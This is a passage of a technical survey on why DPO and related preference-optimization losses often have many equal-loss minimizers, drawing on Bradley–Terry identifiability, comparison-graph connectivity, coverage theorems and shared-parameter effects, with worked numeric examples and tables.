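Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, call a Bradley–Terry model identifiable when the choice probabilities for the compared pairs determine its parameters. Identifiability depends on which pairs the raters saw, while separation depends on how they answered, so an identifiable model can still have separated data. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a connected comparison graph makes the model identifiable, but whether a finite estimate exists still depends on chance.

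Li and Xu prove that a unique, finite estimate exists with high probability once the number of answers exceeds a constant times

B³ · μ · d^(3/2) · (log of the number of alternatives)³.

Here d is the number of free parameters, μ measures how unevenly the comparisons cover them, and B bounds the odds in any compared pair. The upsets that make the estimate finite become rarer as B grows. The theorem assumes an identifiable model. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, this requires the comparisons to connect all possible responses.

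### What the limiting policies look like

Fisch and colleagues analyze DPO assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The margins can then vary independently, and each adds its own term log(1 + e^(−βm)) to the loss. It follows that, for any positive β, every global minimizer has an infinite margin on every pair (their Proposition 1).

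By Corollary 1, if the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the global minimizers are the policies that give zero probability to the rejected responses and positive probability to every chosen response. Because those positive probabilities can be arbitrarily small, the minimizers include policies that almost never produce any chosen response and put nearly all their probability on text outside the dataset. Fisch and colleagues describe this as an unusual kind of overfitting, in which the model almost never produces anything like the good answers it trained on.

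A dataset with one pair per prompt meets the assumption about pairs, but a neural network violates the one about parameters, and this affects which limits training can approach.

A softmax cannot output a probability of exactly zero, so for a language model the corollary describes limits, and on the way to a limit its condition is not precise enough. Suppose that A and B both have probability t, and t shrinks towards zero. The rejected response vanishes and the chosen one always has positive probability, but the odds stay at 1, below the reference policy's 2, and the loss stays at log 3, or 1.10. If A has probability t and B has t², the loss goes to zero, although the probability of A does too. What decides both cases is the ratio:

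the DPO loss approaches zero exactly when π(y_l)/π(y_w) approaches zero for every observed pair.

The ratio also applies to datasets in which pairs share responses. If raters choose A over B and B over C, then B is the chosen response in the second pair, but its probability must still become negligible relative to A's.

The next table gives four policies for the unanimous labels, with β = 1.

| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) + π(D) | Margin | DPO loss per label |
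|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.0020 | 0.398 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | over 0.99999 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | over 0.99999 | 13.1 | 0.000002 |

The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, whether the policy answers A 60% of the time or once in a million. The policy that answers A 98% of the time has the highest loss of the four because it gives B more probability relative to A than the others do.

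### Why β does not stop the growth

β sets the pull towards the reference policy, but Azar and colleagues showed that this pull weakens as preferences become more one-sided, so a large β does not keep the margin small when all raters agree. When a share p of raters prefers A to B, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A against B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If 99% prefer A, raising β from 1 to 10 reduces this factor from 99 to 1.58. If all of them prefer A, the factor is infinite for every β.

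With few labels, the data can be one-sided even when people's preferences are not. Azar and colleagues consider a case where 80% of people prefer one response. Three raters then all agree 52% of the time, and ten raters all agree 11% of the time. They argue that standard RLHF is less vulnerable because its reward models underfit, with regularization keeping the rewards finite where a perfect fit would make them infinite.

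"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also tests DPO and IPO on three actions, with one label for each pair, all consistent with one ranking. Each run trained a softmax policy for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. DPO converged to the top action at every regularization strength tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the regularization was strong.

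They also report that DPO gives zero probability to an action that never wins. However, in the dataset printed for that experiment, raters preferred each of two actions over the other once and never compared the third. The DPO loss therefore does not depend on the third action, so this dataset cannot have produced the result. A dataset in which raters compared the third action with another and always rejected it would produce that result.

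The effect of β on speed is visible in the slope of the loss. At margin m, the loss falls at a rate of β/(1 + e^(βm)) per unit of margin, which is positive for any finite m. Suppose that gradient descent could adjust the margin directly, in small steps from zero. After a time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the margin satisfies

β·m + e^(β·m) = 1 + β²·t.

For large t it is close to log(β²t)/β, which grows slowly but without limit.

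| Training time t | Margin, β = 0.1 | Margin, β = 1 | Margin, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 9.2 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 13.8 | 1.84 |

A large β makes the loss steep at first and then nearly flat, so the margin rises early and slows down early, but it keeps growing in every column. Fisch and colleagues likewise say that β can limit how fast the optimizer approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches.

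Real training runs stop, so β does influence the margin of a finished model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models a run that ends when the slope of the loss falls to a fixed tolerance. In this model, the final margin is largest at an intermediate β and shrinks towards zero as β grows beyond it. The largest achievable margin depends only on the tolerance. In experiments on the HelpSteer3 preference data, the trained model likewise ended furthest from the reference policy at an intermediate β, between 0.0025 and 0.003. The final margin depends on when training stops because no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss for these labels.

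### A fixed target margin

IPO's squared penalty makes a finite margin optimal even when every rater agrees. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, a uniform reference policy and raters who always prefer the first action. DPO gives that action probability 1 in the limit, whatever the regularization strength τ. IPO gives it probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1, so τ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

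In the four-response example with unanimous labels, τ = 0.5 gives IPO a target margin of 1, and any policy with π(A) = 5.44·π(B) has zero loss. This fixes the ratio of the two probabilities but not their sum. A policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.11 for A and B minimizes the loss, and so does one with 10⁻⁶ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix. They exclude this case from their proof that IPO has a unique minimizer by considering only policies that can produce exactly the same actions as the policy that generated the comparisons.

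A drawback of the fixed target is that one rater who prefers A produces the same margin as a hundred who all do, so the margin no longer reflects the amount of evidence. Fisch and colleagues prove a related result about chains of preferences. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the target margin is 1, IPO places A and C two units apart. Adding a label that prefers A to C shrinks that distance to 4/3, even though the label agrees with the order, because its target is also 1. IPO always has a finite solution, but the gaps in that solution depend on which pairs the raters happened to compare.

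### Soft and repeated labels

A soft label assigns a share of each judgment to the rejected response, for instance by counting "A over B" as 95% for A and 5% for B. The loss then reaches its minimum at a finite DPO margin, log(0.95/0.05)/β. With β = 1 this is 2.94, which gives odds of 38 for A against B. Soft labels don't further constrain the probabilities of C and D.

Statisticians have long made a similar adjustment by adding artificial wins. Conner and Grant proposed in 2000 to add a small number ε of them in each direction between every two competitors, including those who never met. This always gives a unique, finite estimate, but Yan shows that the choice of ε can change the ranking. In an example with four competitors, ε = 0.1 ranks the second above the fourth, and ε = 0.5 reverses their order.

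Yan's version adds the artificial wins only to pairs that actually met. In the same example, it gives one ranking for all six values of ε from 0.001 to 2. The estimate is unique and finite if and only if the comparisons connect all the competitors, so Yan's adjustment solves the problem of one-sided results but does not remove the free constants. Conner and Grant's adjustment also removes the free constants, but only by adding comparisons that never took place. For a language model, these would be ties between responses that no rater has seen.

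When the real results are one-sided, ε also determines the size of the gap. In Yan's example, the first competitor beat the fourth in their only game, and no other games connect them. The estimated odds between them are (1 + ε)/ε, which is 2 for ε = 1 and 1,001 for ε = 0.001. Li and Xu note more generally that, when the data are separated, the strength of the added regularizer mainly determines how large the estimate is. Similarly, using a soft label of 95% instead of 99% lowers the optimal odds of A against B from 198 to 38.

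Collecting several labels for the same pair can reveal real disagreement. If a share p of people prefers A, the chance that n raters all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this to prove that, if the comparison graph is connected, the probability that a finite estimate exists tends to 1 as every compared pair receives more comparisons. Once each compared pair has a win in both directions, a connected graph is also strongly connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that, under the same conditions and with a fixed number of competitors, the estimate converges to the true ratings.

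Avoiding unanimous pairs takes a large number of raters by the standards of preference datasets. For 100,000 separate pairs, each with a true preference of 80%, the expected number of unanimous pairs falls below one only with at least 52 raters per pair. The extra labels would add no lines to the comparison graph, so they would not determine the free constants.

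## How much preference data would fix the policy

A prompt has exactly one minimizing policy only if the comparisons connect all its possible responses. For IPO, this condition is also sufficient. DPO also requires that a chain of wins lead from each response to every other. Unlimited labels on every compared pair provide these chains if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards. Even with such labels, SLiC can have many minimizers, because evenly split labels on a pair do not fix the margin between its two responses.

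### When every response can appear in the data

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove a uniqueness result for DPO in an appendix. They draw both responses of each pair independently from a sampling distribution μ, let raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and average the loss over infinitely many labels. The optimal RLHF policy then minimizes the DPO loss whatever μ is. If μ gives every possible response a positive probability, it is the only minimizer. (The statement of the theorem names IPO where its proof treats DPO.)

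The slope of the loss shows why the condition matters. As log π(y) rises, the loss falls at the rate

2β · μ(y) · (average over y′ drawn from μ of [p(y ≻ y′) − σ(β·(f(y) − f(y′)))]).

The bracket is the difference between the share of raters who prefer y to y′ and the share that the policy predicts, so it is zero for the optimal policy. The factor μ(y) is zero for any response that the data can't contain, so the slope for that response is zero whatever probability the policy gives it. When μ leaves out some responses, Calandriello and colleagues can therefore move probability from the sampled responses to the unsampled ones, much as Hejna and colleagues did, and still have a minimizer. Some minimizers give the sampled responses arbitrarily small probabilities.

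A language model that generates its own pairs formally satisfies the condition for uniqueness, because a softmax gives every response some probability. But the theorem is about infinitely many labels. Training minimizes a loss over a finite dataset, where μ(y) = 0 for every response missing from the data.

Uniqueness also doesn't require full support. Drawing both responses from μ eventually compares every response with every other, which gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs for N responses, while a connected graph needs only N − 1 pairs. In the four-response example, suppose the true rewards are log 3 for A, C and D and 0 for B, with β = 1, and that each of three pairs receives four labels.

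| Pair | Labels | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 for A, 1 for B | log 3 |
| C–B | 3 for C, 1 for B | log 3 |
| C–D | 2 for C, 2 for D | 0 |

These twelve labels have one DPO minimizer, (0.462, 0.077, 0.346, 0.115), which is also the RLHF optimum for the true rewards. Adding the pairs A–C, A–D and B–D would not affect uniqueness, because the three margins already determine the margins of those pairs. With noisy labels, the extra pairs would make the estimate more accurate. Removing C–D would leave the probability of D unconstrained.

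### Counting the pairs

Connecting N responses takes at least N − 1 pairs, which is only three pairs for four responses but far too many to collect for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of exactly 20 tokens, so connecting them takes about 10^94 pairs for a single prompt. Eight billion people each comparing one pair per second since the Big Bang would have compared fewer than 10^28 pairs.

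Even if the data had to connect only the plausible responses, there would be 10^20 of them if ten tokens were plausible at each of the 20 positions. Connecting them all would still leave each implausible response as a component of its own, and the policy could move any amount of probability to the implausible responses without changing the loss.

Real preference datasets contain about one pair per prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) counts the distinct pairs in two of Nvidia's datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

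| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows without ties | 6,766 | 36,299 |
| Prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with one distinct pair | 6,764 | 22,112 |
| Prompts with several pairs | 1 | 644 |
| Prompts whose comparisons form a cycle | 0 | 1 |

Only one prompt in HelpSteer2 has two pairs, and those pairs share no response, so they form two separate components. In HelpSteer3, 97% of prompts have a single distinct pair. It has over 13,000 more rows than prompts, but the extra rows either repeat a pair or belong to the 644 prompts with several pairs. Each dataset also has one row that compares a response with itself.

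Because there are almost no cycles, almost no pair is redundant, but a single pair removes only one of a prompt's free dimensions. The counts cover the rows that Khorasani and colleagues trained on, after they removed 1,911 ties from HelpSteer2 and 2,160 from HelpSteer3. A tie, treated as a label split evenly between two responses, would also link them, so removing ties can remove links.

Khorasani and colleagues made the count for a related reason, to estimate how noisy the raters are on each prompt. They proved that this requires several comparisons on the same prompt whose known preference strengths can't all be explained by one fixed offset per response. No HelpSteer2 prompt meets that condition, and only 12 HelpSteer3 prompts do. The researchers therefore fitted one noise function across all prompts, which relies on prompts resembling one another.

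### What coverage theorems promise

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets usually ask whether the trained policy will score nearly as well as the best one, which is a weaker requirement than a unique minimizer. Their answers depend on coverage, meaning how much of the response space the data reach.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, use the strongest version, global coverage. It requires a constant C such that, for every policy π and every response y,

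π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C.

The pairs come from the reference policy, so the ratio measures how much more often a policy produces y than y appears in the data. Since π may put all its probability on one response, C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 10 in the four-response example. With 10^94 responses, some response has a reference probability of at most 10^−94, so C is at least 10^94. A softmax always satisfies the assumption with some finite C, but any bound based on a constant that large is useless.

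Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods like DPO to converge to the optimal policy. Their proof of necessity assumes that DPO's implicit rewards, including the normalizer, match the true rewards on the reference policy's responses up to a small average squared error ε. This assumption is more favorable to DPO than practice is, because the Bradley–Terry loss alone would leave a constant per prompt undetermined even on those responses.

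Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Let ε = 0.01 and β = 1, and suppose the implicit rewards of the first two responses are both too low by √ε = 0.1. The policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL penalty is infinite and the RLHF objective J is minus infinity. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of 10^−50 instead of zero, that response would add about 10.7 to the penalty, which is finite but far larger than any reward at stake in the example.

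The error in this example is the same for both covered responses, so it does not change their margin and no label could reveal it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that it extends to other methods that train on fixed pairs. When global coverage fails, these methods have no guarantee on J.

A weaker assumption can still support a useful guarantee if the loss changes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover one policy by

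C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π.

In the four-response example, the reference policy has C = 1, the RLHF optimum has 1.09, and a policy that always answers A has 2.5. The policy that always answers D has the largest value, 10.

Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO margin with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). Their theorem compares the average true reward of the trained policy with that of any other policy π*, without a KL penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of π* by at most a constant times

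V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of labeled pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and the true rewards lie between 0 and R. V is the largest gap the method allows between the implicit rewards of any two responses. The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the pairs, and that the class Π contains the optimal policy for the method's regularized objective.

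If the best policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, C(π*) is large and the bound gives only a weak guarantee of matching it. But the reference policy always has C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because its guarantees depend on the largest C over all policies in the class, even when the target policy is well covered.

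χPO doesn't make the minimizer unique. Its loss still depends on a difference between two responses, so a constant added to z + log z for both cancels, and every component keeps its free constant. What limits the damage is the bound V, which applies to unseen responses as well. Some response must have a ratio z of at most 1, because the probabilities sum to one. Every other response can therefore rise to at most 1 + V/β times its reference probability. With V = 2 and β = 0.1 that is a factor of 21, whereas the same bound on DPO's implicit rewards would allow a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. For long texts even the factor of 21 leaves much undecided, because nearly all of the reference policy's own probability lies on responses that no rater has seen.

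The term log |Π| can also depend on N. If the policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for each response, log |Π| grows in proportion to N, so n would have to grow with it. The bound is informative only for a much smaller class of policies, and using such a class assumes that labels on some responses carry over to others.

### How strongly the graph is connected

A graph is either connected or not, but two connected graphs can differ greatly in how much they reveal per label. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a connectivity degree for this. For two score functions that the model could learn, let h be the difference between them. The degree is the smallest value, over all such h, of

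(average of (h(y) − h(y′))² over compared pairs) / (variance of h over the test distribution).

The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on the compared pairs, and the denominator measures how much they differ where the model will be used. A value of zero means two functions can fit the comparisons identically and still differ elsewhere. When every response has its own score, this happens exactly when the comparisons leave part of the test distribution unlinked. Pukdee and colleagues show that in this setting the degree is equivalent to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two.

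The next table applies the definition to responses with separate scores, equally frequent pairs and a uniform test distribution.

| Comparisons | Number of pairs for 1,000 responses | Degree, 4 responses | Degree, 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate pairs with no response in common | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| a chain, each response with the next | 999 | 0.78 | 0.00001 |
| one response with each of the others | 999 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
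| every response with every other | 499,500 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

The chain and the comparisons against one fixed response both determine the policy with the minimum number of pairs. In the chain, however, errors accumulate from one link to the next, and the degree shrinks with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every response with one fixed response achieves half the degree of a complete comparison using a tiny share of the pairs.

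Pukdee and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the squared error in the learned margins over the test distribution is at most a term that shrinks with more data, divided by the connectivity degree. They assume that the scores are bounded and that the model class contains the true score function. The bound grows without limit as the degree approaches zero, and at zero it gives no guarantee.

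They also measured the degree on real data. They trained four linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
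| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP has the best-connected comparisons but ranks second in accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller margins. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, yet accuracy on it is slightly lower. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin size. In their synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when connectivity was high.

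The degrees in the table are positive only because a linear model on shared embeddings has far fewer parameters than there are responses. If each response had its own separate score, the degrees would all be zero. The experiments also use reward models, whereas a policy trained with DPO has to divide probability among all responses as well as rank those in a test set.

### More responses per prompt

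The simplest way to add links is to compare more than two responses to the same prompt. Linking K responses leaves N − K free dimensions, instead of the N − 2 left by a single pair.

Common practice often discards comparisons that raters have already supplied. In best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates and not of possible responses, a developer draws N answers from a model, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst candidate or a random other one. With eight candidates, this pair links two responses and leaves six unlinked, although picking the best of eight implies that it beat all seven others. Keeping all seven comparisons would link the eight responses in the efficient pattern of one against each of the rest.

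Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find that a larger pool of candidates widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen responses concentrate near the top and comparisons among middling ones become rare. They recommend large pools when labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating candidates is the bottleneck. In their model the better response always wins, so the labels never conflict. If the scores are unbounded, the training loss therefore has no finite minimizer, as with any one-sided DPO dataset.

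*Beyond Pairs* takes the graph itself as the training signal. In this paper Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, sort K sampled responses into ranked classes, for example answers that pass a test and answers that fail it. Each response then competes against everything in the lower classes at once. With s(y) = β·f(y), a response y contributes

log(1 + sum of exp(s(y′) − s(y)) over all responses y′ in lower classes).

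For a single pair, this loss is the DPO loss. If there are at least two classes, every response is linked to every response in the other classes, so all K responses, including tied ones, belong to one connected component. If the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, there is only one class, so there are no links and no training signal. Liu and colleagues can fix the all-wrong case by adding a verified solution that ranks above the failures, which connects the failures because each is linked to that solution.

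As with DPO, shifting all K responses by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and when the rankings are one-sided, no finite margins minimize it. Liu and colleagues add a KL term to keep the policy near its starting point, and they report better results than pairwise DPO on mathematics and programming tasks. The gain reflects how well the loss uses the K responses, since it still doesn't link them to any response outside the sample.

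### Fresh samples from the current policy

If comparisons can't link all responses, they might at least link the ones the policy currently produces. If training has moved probability to an unseen response, sampling from the policy will soon produce that response, and it can then be compared with others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* argues for this kind of iterative training, with a new dataset and reference policy in each round.

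In the idealized case, sampling fresh pairs from the current policy removes the ambiguity. A policy is a stationary point of online DPO if the expected update leaves it unchanged when it generates the pairs. Calandriello and colleagues show that the optimal RLHF policy is such a point under the Bradley–Terry model. Any other stationary point that gives every response some probability would also have to minimize the DPO loss on pairs sampled from that same policy, and their uniqueness theorem allows only one such minimizer. The other minimizers for a fixed dataset are therefore not stationary once the policy generates its own data.

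However, the correction can be slow. For example, the policy (0.006, 0.001, 0.745, 0.248) minimizes the loss on the A–B labels but rarely answers A or B. Suppose we draw two responses from it at random.

| Sampled pair | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| the same response twice | 62% |
| C and D | 37% |
| A or B with C or D | 1.4% |

Only the pairs in the last row connect the old component {A, B} with the rest, so they provide exactly the missing information. With the true rewards above, half of all raters would choose A over C, while this policy's implicit rewards predict fewer than 1%. But such a pair appears only about once in 72 draws.

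Calandriello and colleagues propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from a blend of the current and reference policies, proportional to π^(1−w) · π_ref^w. With w = 1/2, the share of connecting pairs in this example rises to 17%. A developer could also pair each new response with one from the existing data, which makes every pair a connecting pair.

This choice matters more for real text, because long samples almost never match earlier ones. A pair of fresh responses then forms its own component, linked to no other responses. Replacing the dataset in each round can also remove earlier constraints. If the new loss contains only new pairs, it no longer constrains the odds within the old pairs, which persist only as far as the round's starting point preserves them.

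Results on language models are mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either static responses from UltraFeedback or responses freshly sampled from the model being trained. The preference model PairRM labeled both kinds. The table gives win rates in percent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
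|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| static, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Fresh data helped Llama-3 about three times as much as static data in the first round. Zephyr gained more from static data (12.7 points) than from fresh data (5.6 points). After Zephyr had trained on static data, fresh data was the better choice for the second round. Phi-2 got worse with fresh data in both comparisons.

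Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model first needs diverse responses, then gains more from high-quality ones, which an already good model can generate itself. This fits the coverage argument, because a weak model's samples link only the poor responses it already prefers, and comparing those gives the loss no information about much better responses. However, the experiment measures the quality of typical answers, not how many policies fit the data equally well. Both kinds of data came from finite samples that left nearly every possible response without a link.

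## What shared parameters change

The equal-loss families counted so far assume a table with one adjustable number for every possible response. In a language model, all the probabilities come from the same parameters, so a training step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair. Sharing parameters could therefore remove the ambiguity if a few comparisons were enough to determine the probabilities of all other responses. It can also make the chosen response less probable, which never happens when training a table on a single pair.

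### Features in place of separate entries

The simplest policy with shared parameters describes each response y by d numbers, its features φ(y), and learns one weight for each feature:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(φ(y)·θ) / Z.

Here θ is the list of weights, φ(y)·θ is the sum of the features times their weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In a margin Z cancels, as before:

m = (φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)) · θ.

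The loss depends on the weights only through the feature differences between compared responses, so changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to all these differences leaves every margin the same. The margins determine the policy only if the observed differences span the feature differences between all possible responses. A tabular policy is the special case in which each response has its own feature, and it needs N − 1 pairs for N responses. A policy with 4,000 features needs at most 4,000 well-chosen pairs, however many responses there are.

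In the four-response example, three of four raters prefer A to B and nobody compares C or D. Suppose the policy has a single feature, such as whether the response cites a source, which is 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The margin of A over B is then θ, so with β = 1 the loss is lowest at θ = log 3. The only minimizer is (0.5, 0.083, 0.375, 0.042), so the comparison of A with B determines all four probabilities.

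Whether the one-feature policy assigns the right probabilities depends on the feature. If people value C and D as highly as A, the optimal RLHF policy is (0.462, 0.077, 0.346, 0.115). The one-feature policy gets the odds of A against C right, but it makes D a third as likely relative to A as it should be, because it treats every response without a source the same way as B. If we add a second feature that only D has, the data don't constrain its weight, so they no longer determine the probability of D.

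Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, connect this picture to neural networks. When β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, the log-ratio of a response is approximately linear in the change in the parameters. The features are the derivatives of log π_ref(y) with respect to each parameter.

For a language model, d is the number of parameters, which is much larger than the number of pairs and much smaller than the number of possible responses. If an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on the 36,299 rows of HelpSteer3, the margins constrain at most 36,299 of its 8 billion parameter directions. Some of the others may have no effect on the policy. But if the slopes for an unseen response are not a combination of the observed differences, some change of the parameters alters the probability of that response while leaving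 every margin unchanged to first order. Sharing parameters thus makes the equal-loss family smaller than it would be for a table, but doesn't reduce it to a single policy.

### A unique policy can be the wrong one

With few enough parameters the minimizer is unique, but the model may then be misspecified, meaning that the data contain preferences the policy cannot express. Gopalan and colleagues analyze this case with unlimited labels from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that, among the implicit rewards the policy class can express, DPO picks those whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, one per pair, each weighted by how often raters compared that pair.

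Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy and a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / Z.

In this class the score of a₃ always lies midway between the other two, but the true rewards put a₁ in the middle. No θ can reproduce the preferences, so the result depends on which pairs the raters saw most often. The table shows the outcomes for β = 1.

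| Training | θ | π(a₁) | π(a₂) | π(a₃) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only a₁ against a₃ | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

Raters prefer a₁ to a₃ 73% of the time. The policy can match this only by raising θ, which takes probability away from a₂, the best response. Training on these labels therefore makes the policy worse than the reference, even with infinitely many labels that reflect the raters' true preferences. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs when the other pairs are rare rather than absent, if β is large enough. They add that two-stage RLHF within the same class can never lower the average reward. Their remedy, AuxDPO, puts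 extra variables into the DPO loss so that the implicit rewards can move outside the class.

The reference policy in this example covers all three responses equally, so missing coverage does not cause the error. With a tabular policy, the pair frequencies would not affect the minimizer as long as the comparisons linked all three responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* separates this kind of error from the error that occurs when no single score per response can represent the preferences, as when they form a cycle. A larger network can remove the first error but not the second.

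A language model's policy class can be too small to express every reward function and still be too large for the preference data to determine a unique policy within it.

### Gradient descent on a table

Many policies have the same loss, but training won't necessarily reach a bad one. Gopalan and colleagues raise this point about a counterexample by Song and colleagues, in which implicit rewards close to the true ones lead to a policy far from the reference. The counterexample proves that such rewards exist, but it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce them.

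For a table the answer can be worked out exactly. Let the table store one logit (the score that goes into the softmax) for each response, and start from the reference policy. The margin of A over B increases with A's logit and decreases with B's, at the same rate, and doesn't depend on the logits of C and D. Each step of gradient descent therefore raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves the other two alone. With three labels for A, one for B and β = 1, training stops when the margin is log 3, so each of the two logits has moved by 0.55. The policy is then

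(0.573, 0.096, 0.248, 0.083).

C and D each lose 17% of their probability because the softmax renormalizes when A gains, but the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. This policy is a harmless member of the two-dimensional equal-loss family.

The same reasoning applies to any dataset. In each gradient step, a label's contribution changes two logits in the same component by equal and opposite amounts, so the logit changes within each component sum to zero. The margins determine the logits in a component only up to an additive constant, and the zero sum fixes that constant. If the loss attains its minimum, gradient descent with small steps converges to the minimizing logits closest to the starting logits.

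The choice amounts to a guess about the unseen responses. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards in the example are 0.55 for A, −0.55 for B and 0 for C and D. These rewards imply that 63% of raters would choose A over C, but no label supports that number. If C is as good as A, the optimal policy would give C more probability than this one does.

For a single pair, the chosen response's logit rises while no other logit does, so its probability must increase. With unanimous labels, the logits keep moving for as long as training continues, and the probability of A approaches one. The policies that answer A once in a million times have the same loss, but gradient descent on a tabular policy that starts from π_ref never comes near them.

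Unseen responses can still gain for a time. If both logits have moved by δ, the unseen responses hold more probability than at the start as long as

δ < log(π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w)).

This requires a rejected response that was more probable than the chosen one. For example, suppose the reference probabilities are 2% for the chosen response, 50% for the rejected one and 48% for all others combined. When the margin reaches 3.2, the chosen response has risen to 15% and the others to 71%. As the margin grows further, the chosen response comes to hold most of the probability.

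### How one update moves other responses

With shared parameters, a step on one pair has a direct effect on every response. Let φ(y) now stand for the slopes of log π(y) with respect to the parameters of the current model. After a small step on a pair, log π(y) changes by approximately

s · φ(y) · (φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)), where s = η · β · (1 − σ(β·m))

and η is the learning rate. Putting y_w in place of y gives the change for the chosen response:

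s · (|φ(y_w)|² − φ(y_w)·φ(y_l)).

The chosen response loses probability when φ(y_w)·φ(y_l) is larger than |φ(y_w)|². This requires the rejected response's gradient φ(y_l) to be larger than φ(y_w) and to point in a similar direction. Pushing the rejected response down then lowers the chosen response by more than the direct push raises it. In a tabular policy, |φ(y_w)|² − φ(y_w)·φ(y_l) equals 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is always positive, so this does not happen. Four papers describe versions of this effect in increasingly realistic models.

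### A bag-of-words model

Fisch and colleagues study a policy that draws every token independently from the same distribution. It has one parameter for each token in the vocabulary, and for responses of length n

log π(y) = c(y)·θ − n · log(sum of e^(θ_i) over all tokens i),

where c(y) counts how often each token occurs in y. Suppose that the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "dog", that responses have three tokens, and that the model starts with all θ equal to zero. Each of the 64 possible responses has probability 1/64. The dataset is one pair, "the cat sat" over "the dog sat".

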